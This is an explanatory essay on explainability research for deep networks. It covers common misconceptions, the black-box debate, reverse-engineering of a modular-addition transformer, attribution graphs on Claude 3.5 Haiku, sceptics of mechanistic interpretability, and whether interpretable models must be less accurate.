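# Misconceptions about deep learning systems and how explainability research tries to correct them

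## Deep networks and the effort to correct beliefs about them

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns one set of numbers into another through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its behaviour depends on adjustable values, often billions of them, which an automatic procedure sets from examples. Deep networks label photographs, translate, write computer code and hold conversations. Nobody specifies rule by rule how they do this, so people have to find out afterwards what a network computes. Many beliefs about this spread before anyone had checked them. Explainability research, or XAI (short for "explainable AI"), is the effort by computer scientists, philosophers and cognitive scientists to describe what trained networks do and why.

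### Units, weights and training

The building block is the unit, or artificial neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and puts the total through a simple fixed function:

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The x's are the inputs, the w's the weights and b the constant. The result, a, is the unit's activation for those inputs. A common choice of f turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For example, if a unit with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5 receives 1 and 0.5, its activation is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. Swapping the two inputs lowers the total to −0.5, so the activation is 0.

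Units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input variables (such as the pixels of an image, or an applicant's age and income), each later layer receives the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the output. "Deep" means only that there are many layers between the first and the last. A layer's activations form a vector, a list of numbers that represents a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A feature is a property that the network has learned to detect, and it often corresponds to a direction in that space.

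The weights start out random. The training program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one (the loss, L), and computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size, and repeats the process with more examples. People choose the arrangement of layers, the data and the loss, but not the individual weights, and a trained cat detector contains no line of code that tests for whiskers.

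In an image network, the units are often filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that the program slides across the picture, computing the same weighted sum at every position. A filter whose weights match a vertical edge therefore gives a high number wherever one appears. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, and the last layer gives one score for each category, such as "tabby cat" or "ambulance".

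A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each possible next token. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. It is about 1.39 if p was 0.25, and 0.69 if p was 0.5. To write, the program picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses two facts that popular accounts tend to skip. Developers train the model further on sample answers and human ratings, which changes the same weights rather than adding a separate filter. Commercial products also combine the model with instructions, search tools and stored notes, so their behaviour does not depend on the model alone.

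### Explaining a trained network

Anyone with a network's file can read every weight, but reading a billion numbers does not reveal what rule the network follows. Some researchers avoid this problem by building models that are simple enough to understand from the start. Others leave the network unchanged and use a separate method after training to explain its output, which is called a post-hoc explanation. LIME, for instance, makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the network's output on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights of that sum serve as the explanation.

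Mechanistic interpretability is more ambitious. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a search for the mechanisms behind a model's behaviour, meaning the model's parts, what each does, and how they produce the behaviour together. The work is intended for theorists. Researchers form hypotheses about the inside of the network and test them, as in other experimental sciences.

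Both kinds of explanation can misdescribe the network. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model actually computes. A heatmap that highlights the bird and not the branch looks sensible even if it is unfaithful, and a reason that would justify an output may not be the one that produced it.

Philosophy contributes to this work by analysing notions such as explanation and representation, including how unfaithful an account can be and still count as an explanation. *XAI and philosophical work on explanation* (Knoks and Raleigh, 2022) describes the dispute. Andrés Páez holds that an explanation has to be true. A LIME-style sum is a coarse approximation that holds only near one input, so he thinks it cannot explain the output. He allows that it may still give some understanding, as Newton's physics, which is also strictly false, helps an engineer understand a collapsed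 bridge. Will Fleisher is more permissive, arguing that scientific models routinely idealise and people still learn causes from them. Boris Babic and colleagues, writing about medicine, reply that a post-hoc account may have no causal connection with the output and can leave a doctor with "ersatz understanding".

Knoks and Raleigh lean towards Páez and Fleisher, but they identify why networks are a harder case than bridges. People who simplify a physical process know what they are leaving out, but they have no independent understanding of how a network turns input into output, so they have no good idea when the omitted part will start to matter.

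Cognitive science contributes controlled experiments to this effort. Millière (2024) describes an example in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*. In 2023, Kosinski gave GPT-3, an early large language model, a false-belief task, which requires predicting the behaviour of a person who has missed a change in the situation. The model did about as well as nine-year-old children, but it failed when Ullman altered details of the story while keeping the required inference the same. GPT-3 is long obsolete, but the precautions Millière draws from such episodes apply to any model: using new test items that cannot have been in the training data, using pairs of sentences that differ in a single respect, and testing one ability with several tasks.

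Computer science contributes theorems and interventions. In 1943, McCulloch and Pitts proved that networks of simple neuron-like units can compute any logical function. Their proof does not show which computation a particular network has learned through training. To find out, researchers intervene by setting a unit's activation to zero, or replacing it with its value from another input, and then check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts.

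### Eight misconceptions

By 2023 some people inside the field thought that much of it had gone astray. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, listed eight misconceptions that they kept meeting at workshops and conferences:

1. Explanation methods need no purpose; a formula and some attractive pictures will do.
2. One technique is best for every purpose.
3. Benchmarks can rank explanations without a known right answer to compare them with.
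4. A good explanation is one that people find intuitive.
5. Current deep networks happen to learn the concepts that humans use.
6. Every paper on explanation needs a study with human participants.
7. Explanation methods are wrong if someone can trick them.
8. It is harmless to probe a model on inputs unlike anything in its training data.

Counterfactual explanations state what change to an input would have altered the output, and their usefulness depends on why a person wants the explanation. Learning that being younger would have changed a decision doesn't help someone who wants a different result next time, but it is exactly what someone who suspects age discrimination needs to know.

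Seven of the eight misconceptions concern explanation methods and how to judge them. The fifth is a belief about the networks themselves, that each unit stands for a concept such as a wheel or a wing. If that were true, labelling the units would be enough to make the whole network readable. Freiesleben and König call this assumption unwarranted, partly because a network can sort pictures without the concepts that people developed for talking to one another.

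Their paper is openly polemical. They chose not to name papers that make these mistakes, so readers cannot tell how common each belief is. The seventh entry is also open to dispute. They argue that a method does describe some aspect of the model, and that the mistake lies in how people interpret it. That seems too lenient toward a method whose developers advertise it as showing why the network made its decision.

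Lin's more recent list covers six misconceptions about language models and finds some truth in each: that they are just autocomplete, that they give the average of the internet, that they copy their training text, that they remember either everything or nothing about a user, that their safety training is a removable filter, and that they either think like humans or understand nothing.

### False, partly true, untested

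"Misconception" is a loose word for all this, since a belief can be faulty in more than one way.

Some beliefs are plainly false. A user may suppose that a chatbot's model changes as the two of them talk. It does not. As Lin explains, the weights stay fixed once training ends, and anything the product recalls a week later comes from text that it stored elsewhere and fed back in. (The company may use the logs to train a later version, which is a different matter.)

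Other beliefs are true of some networks but not all. Critics argued for decades that neural networks could not recombine familiar parts systematically, as a person who knows "jump" and "walk twice" can immediately understand "jump twice". This was a fair description of many networks, but Millière reports that the outcome depends on the network's design and training. In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained a standard transformer, the design behind today's language models, on a stream of small artificial grammars. Its accuracy and errors on new grammars were much like people's.

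Other beliefs have never been tested, and these are the hardest to notice because they may well be true. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) gives the example of batch normalization, a popular technique that rescales activations during training. The paper that introduced it attributed its success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", roughly the drift in the distribution of activations as the weights change. It never specified how to measure the drift, so readers could not check the claim, and other work suggested that the explanation might be wrong. Later papers nonetheless repeated it as "well-known". Lipton and Steinhardt also criticize their own work, noting that Steinhardt had once written that high-dimensional data give an attacker more room, without running any experiment on the effect of dimension.

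### Borrowed words

Untested beliefs about deep networks often come from the words used to describe them. Researchers say that a network *learns*, *attends* to a word, or *knows* a fact, and each verb brings expectations from human life that no one has argued for.

In 1976, Drew McDermott made the classic complaint about programmers who gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL, which Mitchell (2021) quotes at length in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. A researcher who does this, McDermott wrote, is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott called such names wishful mnemonics and suggested that programmers call the main loop G0034 instead, then see whether they could still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. In another of McDermott's examples, which Read the Sequences'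 *Truly Part of You* reproduces, a program stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two labels. Renaming the second label G1073 leaves only the statement that happiness is a G1073.

The test works just as well on current terms. "Attention" in a transformer is a weighted average. For each position in the text, the model computes weights that sum to one and uses them to mix information from other positions. If this were called G0034, no one would be tempted to conclude that the model was concentrating on a heavily weighted word. "Learning" means adjusting the model's parameters to lower a loss. "Knows that Paris is in France" may mean only that the model answers certain questions correctly, and it may or may not do so when they are worded differently.

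Lipton and Steinhardt found the same habit in modern papers and called it suggestive definition. An author coins a technical term with an everyday meaning, "thus sneaking in connotations without the need to argue for them". Their examples include "curiosity", "fear", "thought vectors" and the "consciousness prior". They also object to calling skin cancer classification "dermatologist-level", because a dermatologist has to cope with unpredictable changes in circumstances, while the classifier had shown low error only on test images drawn from the same source as its training images. Authors make the problem worse by overloading terms that already had an exact meaning and by using what Marvin Minsky called suitcase words, such as "interpretability", which pack several meanings together. Williams and colleagues note that "feature" is also ambiguous, sometimes meaning a part of the network and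 sometimes a property of the input.

The names of tests can also mislead. Mitchell points to datasets with "reading comprehension" or "language understanding" in their titles. When programs outscored people on them, news outlets ran headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading, though the tests covered only narrow versions of those skills. Language models have improved greatly since 2021, and some of the old names may now be accurate. McDermott's rule allows that conclusion as long as the evidence for it comes from something other than the name.

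Experts may describe models in human terms as shorthand, without taking the words literally. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, grant that human analogies have been productive, for example in helping to inspire the practice of having models write out their steps. But they also found that human-like descriptions are becoming more common. They examined 158,847 computer science abstracts, using a small language model to judge whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" where a sentence mentions a system, network or model. The share of abstracts with at least one such human-like sentence rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024, and from just over 40% to 48% among papers on language models. In a separate collection of language-processing papers, interpretability was among the topics with the highest rates. These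 figures measure wording, which is weak evidence of what an author believes.

Critics of human-like wording had seldom tested their assumption that it misleads readers. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) did so in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, an experiment with 815 people in the United States. Most read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, either with human-like wording or without it. Before and after reading, they answered questions on topics including responsibility for harm, loss of control and the replacement of workers. With the two technologies pooled, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect of wording on twelve of thirteen measures and was inconclusive on the last. A separate group read articles warning of catastrophe and became markedly more negative about AI's effect on society, so a single reading can shift opinion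 when the content is alarming enough.

That finding weakens the simplest version of the complaint, though slow effects over years of exposure remain possible. It also does not address McDermott's main concern, because Hou and colleagues tested members of the public, while McDermott was worried about the programmer who names a loop UNDERSTAND and then believes that it understands.

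## Whether a neural network is a black box

Engineers call a device a black box when they can see what goes in and what comes out but not what happens in between. People apply the phrase to deep networks so routinely that it hardly registers as a claim any more. The argument behind it usually goes like this:

1. A large network has billions of weights.
2. Nobody designed the steps by which those weights turn an input into an output.
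3. Therefore nobody can know how the network works.

Anyone who has a neural network's file can inspect everything in it. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a network consists entirely of mathematics and code. Researchers studying one therefore don't have to ask, as physicists do, whether the equations match some reality beyond them. In Nguyen's view, the limit on prediction is how hard these systems are to understand.

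Current language models have too many weights for anyone to keep in mind, but that makes them black boxes only if understanding a network requires keeping its weights in mind. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) quotes Anders Søgaard's version of the worry, which is that people cannot familiarise themselves with that many numbers, let alone hold them in short-term memory while they reconstruct a calculation. Nobody can track the molecules in a tyre either, yet a driver can learn what matters from a pressure gauge. Researchers have to examine a network to find out whether it allows a similarly short description.

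The premise about design is also largely true. Rabiza (2024) notes in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* that, during training, parts of the network take on roles that programmers often did not foresee. But physiologists know a good deal about the kidney, which nobody designed either. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook think that researchers should study a sufficiently complex network as they would an organism, by dividing a behaviour into smaller functions, finding the part that performs each one, and interfering with those parts to check that they do.

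The conclusion also moves from the claim that people do not understand neural networks to the claim that they cannot. When Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", he was describing what people knew at the time. *Black Boxes and Theory Deserts*, by Faries and Raja, goes further and denies that networks, which it discusses as models of the brain, are black boxes by nature. Cognitive scientists look inside networks for the computations and representations that their theory leads them to expect, but cannot match these to units and weights. Faries and Raja blame the theory for this failure. They propose using a notion of information from ecological psychology, which they acknowledge is a radical departure, but one can accept their criticism of the theory without accepting this proposal.

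### Opaque to whom, and about what

Philosophers now mostly treat opacity as relative to the person trying to understand a system. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, proposed in 2009 that a process is opaque to a person if, at a given time, they do not know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge. He used the term "essential opacity" for cases where the person could never know them because of the kind of creature they are. People who make the popular argument that neural networks are black boxes offer evidence of ordinary opacity but conclude that the opacity is essential.

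In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning. A company may keep its system secret. The person affected may lack the training to read code. Or the system may be so large, and work so differently from human reasoning, that even an expert with full access cannot follow it. A disclosure law could address secrecy, and education could address the lack of training, but neither would resolve the third source of opacity.

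In 2020, Kathleen Creel distinguished three kinds of knowledge that can make a computer system transparent: knowledge of the algorithm it follows, of how the code carries out that algorithm, and of what happened on a particular run with particular data and hardware. The code that runs a deep network is short, and a developer can record every activation on a given run. But the developer does not know what algorithm the network learned in training, or which weights do what.

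Which of these gaps matters depends on who is asking. Carlos Zednik argued in 2021 that different stakeholders need different knowledge. A developer looking for a fault has to know which part to change, while a person refused a loan may only want to know which facts about them counted. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) likewise treat a model as a black box relative to someone. Its developers may not understand its computations, experts in the field where it is used may not know its scientific basis, and its users may not be able to make everyday sense of it. A radiologist could find a scan-reading network opaque even after its developers had worked out every step, if those steps corresponded to nothing in medicine.

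### An explanation nobody can use

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, reject the conclusion and argue that scientists can already explain any output of any network, however large. Their example is an 18-layer network from MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital that sorts mammograms by breast tissue density. In testing, it agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time across four categories.

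If a neural network labels an image "dense", that label can be deduced from the pixel values, the arrangement of the layers, every weight and the rule that the program picks the most probable category. This deduction counts as an explanation under a classic account by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, in which explaining an event means deducing it from true premises that include at least one law. A longer list of premises is harder to read, but the deduction stays valid. Erasmus and colleagues make the same case for three other accounts of explanation, one statistical and two causal. They conclude that complexity can prevent people from understanding a network's output but never prevents the output from being explained. They use the word "interpretation" only for turning an explanation into another that people understand better.

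This contradicts Páez, who holds that traditional explanations of such networks are impossible. Schuster and Boge doubt that a network's weights amount to a law, and add that the account has little to do with what explainability researchers do. The doubt about laws is reasonable, since one would expect a law to cover more than a single artefact, but it applies only to versions of the account that need laws. A causal account needs only parts that act on one another, which a network has.

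The more serious problem is that the explanation contains so little useful information. A radiologist who asks whether the network responded to the tissue or to a mark left by the scanner gets the same list of weights either way. Erasmus and colleagues accept this, since they say that the real problem is understanding. They are right that "inexplicable" is the wrong word, but a person who complains about black boxes can make the same complaint by saying that nobody understands the network. Answering that complaint requires a description that is much shorter than the list of weights and still true.

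### A network that adds

Researchers have done this in detail for at least one network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. As on a clock, the count starts again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums. It had a single layer, with an attention step followed by 512 units, and its dimensions imply somewhat over 200,000 weights.

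The network soon got every training sum right but still failed on sums outside the training data. Its accuracy on these climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through that data. By then it must have learned some general rule that nobody had given it.

The rule turned out to be trigonometry. The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. A circle suits the task because going all the way round brings you back to where you started, just as adding 113 does. In detail:

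1. The network converts each input number a into the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how fast the angle grows. It does the same for b.
2. The attention step and the 512 units combine these values to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

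3. For every candidate answer c from 0 to 112, the output weights compute

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

4. The network does this for several values of k, adds up the results for each c, and gives the highest score to the c with the largest total.

The cosine in the third step reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer, because only the right answer leaves an angle that is a whole number of turns. But with a single k, some wrong answers come very close to 1. If k is 14, an answer off by 8 leaves an angle of 112/113 of a turn, whose cosine is 0.998. This network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the five cosines were added with equal weight, the total would be 5 for the right answer and about 1.4 for the answer off by 8.

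An explanation this neat could easily be wishful thinking, so Nanda and colleagues looked for evidence in the network itself. They first applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the table that encodes the input numbers. Only six of 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size, and the rest of the network made significant use of five. They also found that, for 433 of the 512 individual units, a simple formula in sines and cosines of one frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the unit's activation.

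They then replaced the activations of those 433 units with the values from the formulas. The loss rose by just 3%, and accuracy did not change. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the outputs made the loss much worse, whereas deleting any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly hurting performance. Finally, they removed the ten directions that the output weights use (a cosine and a sine for each frequency) from the activations. The loss rose from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from spreading the probability evenly over all 113 answers.

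Nanda and colleagues say that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm, which is a little generous. The formulas do not fit 79 of the units well, and the five frequencies account for only 95% of the variation in the outputs. But the description passed a further test, because it revealed a change during training that the outputs did not. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the trigonometric mechanism formed between roughly passes 1,400 and 9,400, while performance on unseen sums stayed flat. Performance then improved suddenly as the network shed the memorised answers.

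This one case refutes the inference from "nobody designed it" to "nobody can know it", but it does not show that other networks will be as open to analysis, even on the same task. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes work by Zhong and colleagues, who named this algorithm the "clock" and found that similar networks can learn a different one, the "pizza", or several algorithms side by side. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024), which extends the task to sums of more than two numbers, still described fully understanding how transformers do modular addition as a challenge. Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis had taken a great deal of manual work, even though the network performs only one task.

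### Tracing steps in a large model

Single units in a language model are a poor place to start explaining it, since most of them respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), published by researchers at Anthropic in March 2025, describes a way round this problem, in which a second network is trained to imitate the model's blocks of units. This second network, a cross-layer transcoder, contains up to 30 million features. Its training penalises it for having many features active at once, so only about a hundred are active for any one token. People can then look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "Texas".

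On its own the imitation is rough. In an 18-layer test model, swapping in the substitute left the top choice of next token unchanged on 50% of prompts. (They had chosen prompts that the model got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the figure.) To study one particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add correction terms that make up the difference at every step, and they hold the attention weights fixed at the values the original model computed. The result reproduces the model's output exactly for that prompt. It also makes the influence of one feature on another simple to calculate:

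$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here a is the activation of the source feature s, and w is the strength of its connection to the target feature t. The sum of the contributions flowing into a feature determines whether it becomes active. An attribution graph shows these contributions as a network of arrows from the prompt to the output. Pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes but reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows may remain, so researchers group related features by hand to make a diagram that people can read.

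Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024, in case studies that ranged from rhyming to mental arithmetic. In the introductory example, Haiku is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answers "Austin". It might have memorised the link between the two cities, or it might work out the state first. The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". It also showed direct arrows from Dallas to Austin, which were weaker evidence for a shortcut.

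Because the graph describes the substitute model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features found with a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that, at least for this prompt, the model identifies the state and uses it to work out the capital.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their tool gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. They say this figure is hard to quantify precisely, and it rests on their own judgement. Even in the successful cases, they say they found only a small fraction of what was going on in the model, so the figure does not mean that they understand a quarter of it.

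Some of the failures have known causes. One is that the method holds the attention weights fixed, so the graph doesn't show why the model attended to one part of the text rather than another. When Haiku is asked in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the graph traces the answer to a feature that marks option B as correct, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Another cause is the correction terms, which nobody can interpret. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were correction terms, and the team could not trace the source of the model's refusal.

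The substitute may also reach the right output through different steps from the original's. Ameisen and colleagues checked for this by disturbing both in the same way. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, found that in a toy model whose true workings were known in advance, the transcoder could rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of one-step connections, and that the penalty on active features could encourage it to do so. There is preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models.

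In the Dallas example, this error would hide intermediate steps rather than invent them, so it doesn't explain the Texas step, which the swap to California also tested in the original model. The direct arrows from Dallas to Austin are less certain because the error would produce arrows like these.

### The case for giving up

Two months after the attribution graphs appeared, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argued that the whole approach was a mistake. Their first reason is that large networks are complex systems, like the weather. Meteorologists do not follow individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. They say it is only an assumption that a network's reasoning consists of steps a person could grasp.

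They also argue that a leading model is too large to summarize completely. Its weights fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model, the model could have been vastly smaller. Any summary will therefore leave out the rare cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns on interpretability research as "roughly nonexistent" and recount several discouraging results. One group found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a unit in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different set of texts. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. DeepMind researchers later gave lower priority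 to sparse autoencoders, which are related to transcoders, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

That verdict is too harsh. Their list includes heatmaps of important pixels, which were never meant to reveal a mechanism, and it omits the attribution graphs. The argument from size is better, and the adding network supports it. A few lines of trigonometry can replace that network's weights, and it performed slightly better when researchers removed everything else. Nobody should expect such a short and complete description of a model trained on a large part of the internet, but most questions don't require one. Lindsey and colleagues could establish that Haiku used Texas as an intermediate step without knowing what the rest of the model was doing.

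The sceptics are hardest to answer on safety. Someone who has to certify a model wants to know what it will do in situations nobody has thought of, and a method that works on a quarter of prompts is of little help with that. Lindsey and colleagues concede this, warning that their method would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation and that a failure to find a problem should reassure people only modestly.

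Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend studying patterns of activation across many units at once, an approach Hendrycks helped develop. Researchers who use it read and alter the network's internals, so its advocates can hardly think those internals are inaccessible. Their dispute with Anthropic's researchers is about the scale at which to study them.

Afroogh and colleagues, a group of nearly fifty authors, call for a move beyond explainable AI. Despite the paper's broad title, they object specifically to post-hoc explanations that are meant to win users' trust and that use a second model to stand in for the first. They argue that if the stand-in were completely faithful, the original would no longer be a black box, so an explanation of a black box must be either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This follows from their definitions, but it leaves out the possibility of measuring a stand-in's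 faithfulness and improving it, which was the purpose of the interventions on Haiku. They keep the study of a model's internals, which they call "Model-Centered Interpretability", as one of their four ways forward.

They would also rely more on having experts verify a system's outputs. That is sensible, but Kästner and Crook give an example of what testing can miss. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests did not reveal this. Researchers could easily explain the mistake and predict others like it once they had found units inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

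### What is left of the belief

Opinion within the field has shifted back and forth. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes optimism and tens of millions of dollars in funding after early success with an artificially simple model of 512 units, followed by renewed confusion in 2024 and 2025. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, reported in August that success stories were multiplying fast, while outsiders' responses still ranged from scepticism to dismissal. Both descriptions can be accurate, because each success explains only part of a network. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, reviewed the research that November and found that most of it tackles fragments of the problem, such as locating one feature or circuit, and does not add up to an understanding of a whole network. In 2026, Nguyen wrote that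 AI systems perform remarkably well despite limited understanding of how or why they work.

So a modest form of the belief is correct. Nobody can yet explain an arbitrary output of a large network in a way that is short, true and complete enough to predict what the network will do with unfamiliar inputs. Probably no one will ever be able to hold an account of an entire large model in their head. People may still be able to answer particular questions about the model. The figure of one prompt in four describes a single model from 2024 and the first version of one tool, and there is no reason to treat it as an upper limit.

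For most people, though, Claude 3.5 Haiku is a black box because of corporate secrecy, the most ordinary of the reasons Burrell gives. Anthropic has not released the model's weights, so outside researchers could not repeat the Dallas experiment on it even if they understood the method perfectly.

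## Whether accuracy must be paid for in interpretability

One way to avoid the black-box problem is to use only models that people can read from the start, such as short lists of rules. The usual objection is that such models are less accurate. The best-known statement of this objection is in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals from DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA wrote of "an inherent tension between machine learning performance (predictive accuracy) and explainability". It added that deep learning was often the most accurate method and the least explainable, while decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions, were easy to explain but less accurate.

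The programme's manager presented this as a chart at a meeting for applicants the next day. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, placed more than a dozen methods on two axes, prediction accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at the high-accuracy, low-explainability end. The belief is older than the chart. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, quote the claim that "a tradeoff must be made between accuracy and intelligibility" from a 2015 paper on healthcare.

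In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects that the chart is not based on data and that its axes have no units. It is also unclear which algorithms a real version should compare, since comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would hardly be fair. Rudin's larger complaint is that people who believe in the trade-off never try to build an interpretable model, so they never find out whether they needed the black box.

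Rudin is right that the chart is not evidence, though Gunning's slide does carry the word "notional", and the programme aimed to make models more explainable while keeping their performance high. The chart could still be correct, so whether interpretability requires giving up accuracy has to be answered separately.

### What a restriction can cost

Dziugaite and colleagues avoid defining interpretability. They suppose only that, for a given task and audience, someone can sort the models a developer might train into interpretable and not. Let H be the set of all these models, H_I the interpretable ones among them, and R(h) the share of all future cases that model h gets wrong. Since H_I is part of H,

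$$\min_{h \in H} R(h) \le \min_{h \in H_I} R(h)$$

The best interpretable model cannot be more accurate than the best model overall, but the mathematics does not require it to be much less accurate. The two are equally accurate if any of the most accurate models is interpretable.

Developers never find the best model in H, however. They have a limited number of examples and pick the model that does best on those. The error of the model they end up with, ĥ, has two parts:

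$$R(\hat h) = \underbrace{\min_{h \in H} R(h)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(\hat h) - \min_{h \in H} R(h)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

Estimation error comes from fitting chance patterns in the training sample. A richer set of models offers more ways to fit them, so restricting the set may reduce the error. Suppose, hypothetically, that the best model overall errs on 10% of cases and the best interpretable one on 11%. If training on a small sample adds 4 percentage points when the developer considers all models but only 1 when the developer considers just the interpretable ones, the error rate is 14% without the restriction and 12% with it, so requiring interpretability improves accuracy in this case.

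This advantage fades as data accumulate. For simple yes-or-no classification, a standard bound on the estimation error shrinks in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

where m is the number of examples, δ the accepted probability that the bound fails, and d the richness of the set (the largest number of cases that its models can label in every possible way). With enough examples this term approaches zero for both sets, and only the difference between 10% and 11% remains.

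Restricting a program to interpretable rules can also increase the computing time it needs. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule with three alternatives, each a list of conditions that must all hold. Assuming a conjecture that most computer scientists believe, no efficient method can reliably find such a rule from examples when there are many variables. An efficient method does exist if the program may output an equivalent but much longer formula, built from conditions of the form "this or that or the other". With 50 yes-or-no variables, there are a million possible conditions of this form. The short rule is just as accurate because it gives the same answers, but a developer may never find it.

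### Many models, nearly the same accuracy

Whether an accurate interpretable model exists depends on the task. Rudin offers a general reason to expect one, based on what statisticians call the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. It contains every model whose error on the data is within some small margin ε of the best:

$$\{\, h \in H : \hat R(h) \le \hat R(\hat h) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

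Here R̂ is the error rate on the available data. Because data are finite, this set can be large. With 1,000 test cases, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so small differences between models mean little. Rudin points out that quite different methods often perform about equally well on the same data, which suggests that many different models fit. The more varied these models are, the more likely it is that one of them is simple.

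Rudin presents this as a suspicion rather than a proof. The set's size alone would not be enough, because a developer could train the same network ten thousand times from different random weights and get ten thousand members of the set, none of them readable. The set must also contain different kinds of models. The argument is strongest where the outcome is noisy, as when predicting what a person will do two years from now.

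Rudin's main example is of that kind. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, and it takes more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS produced a rival model from data on Broward County, Florida, by minimising

$$\text{share of cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

If λ is 0.01, a rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. The resulting three-rule model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else, it predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that the two models have similar rates of both kinds of error. CORELS found the best possible list in under a minute, so the search is sometimes feasible.

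A long form is also more likely to contain data-entry mistakes, a disadvantage that a test on clean data would not reveal. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

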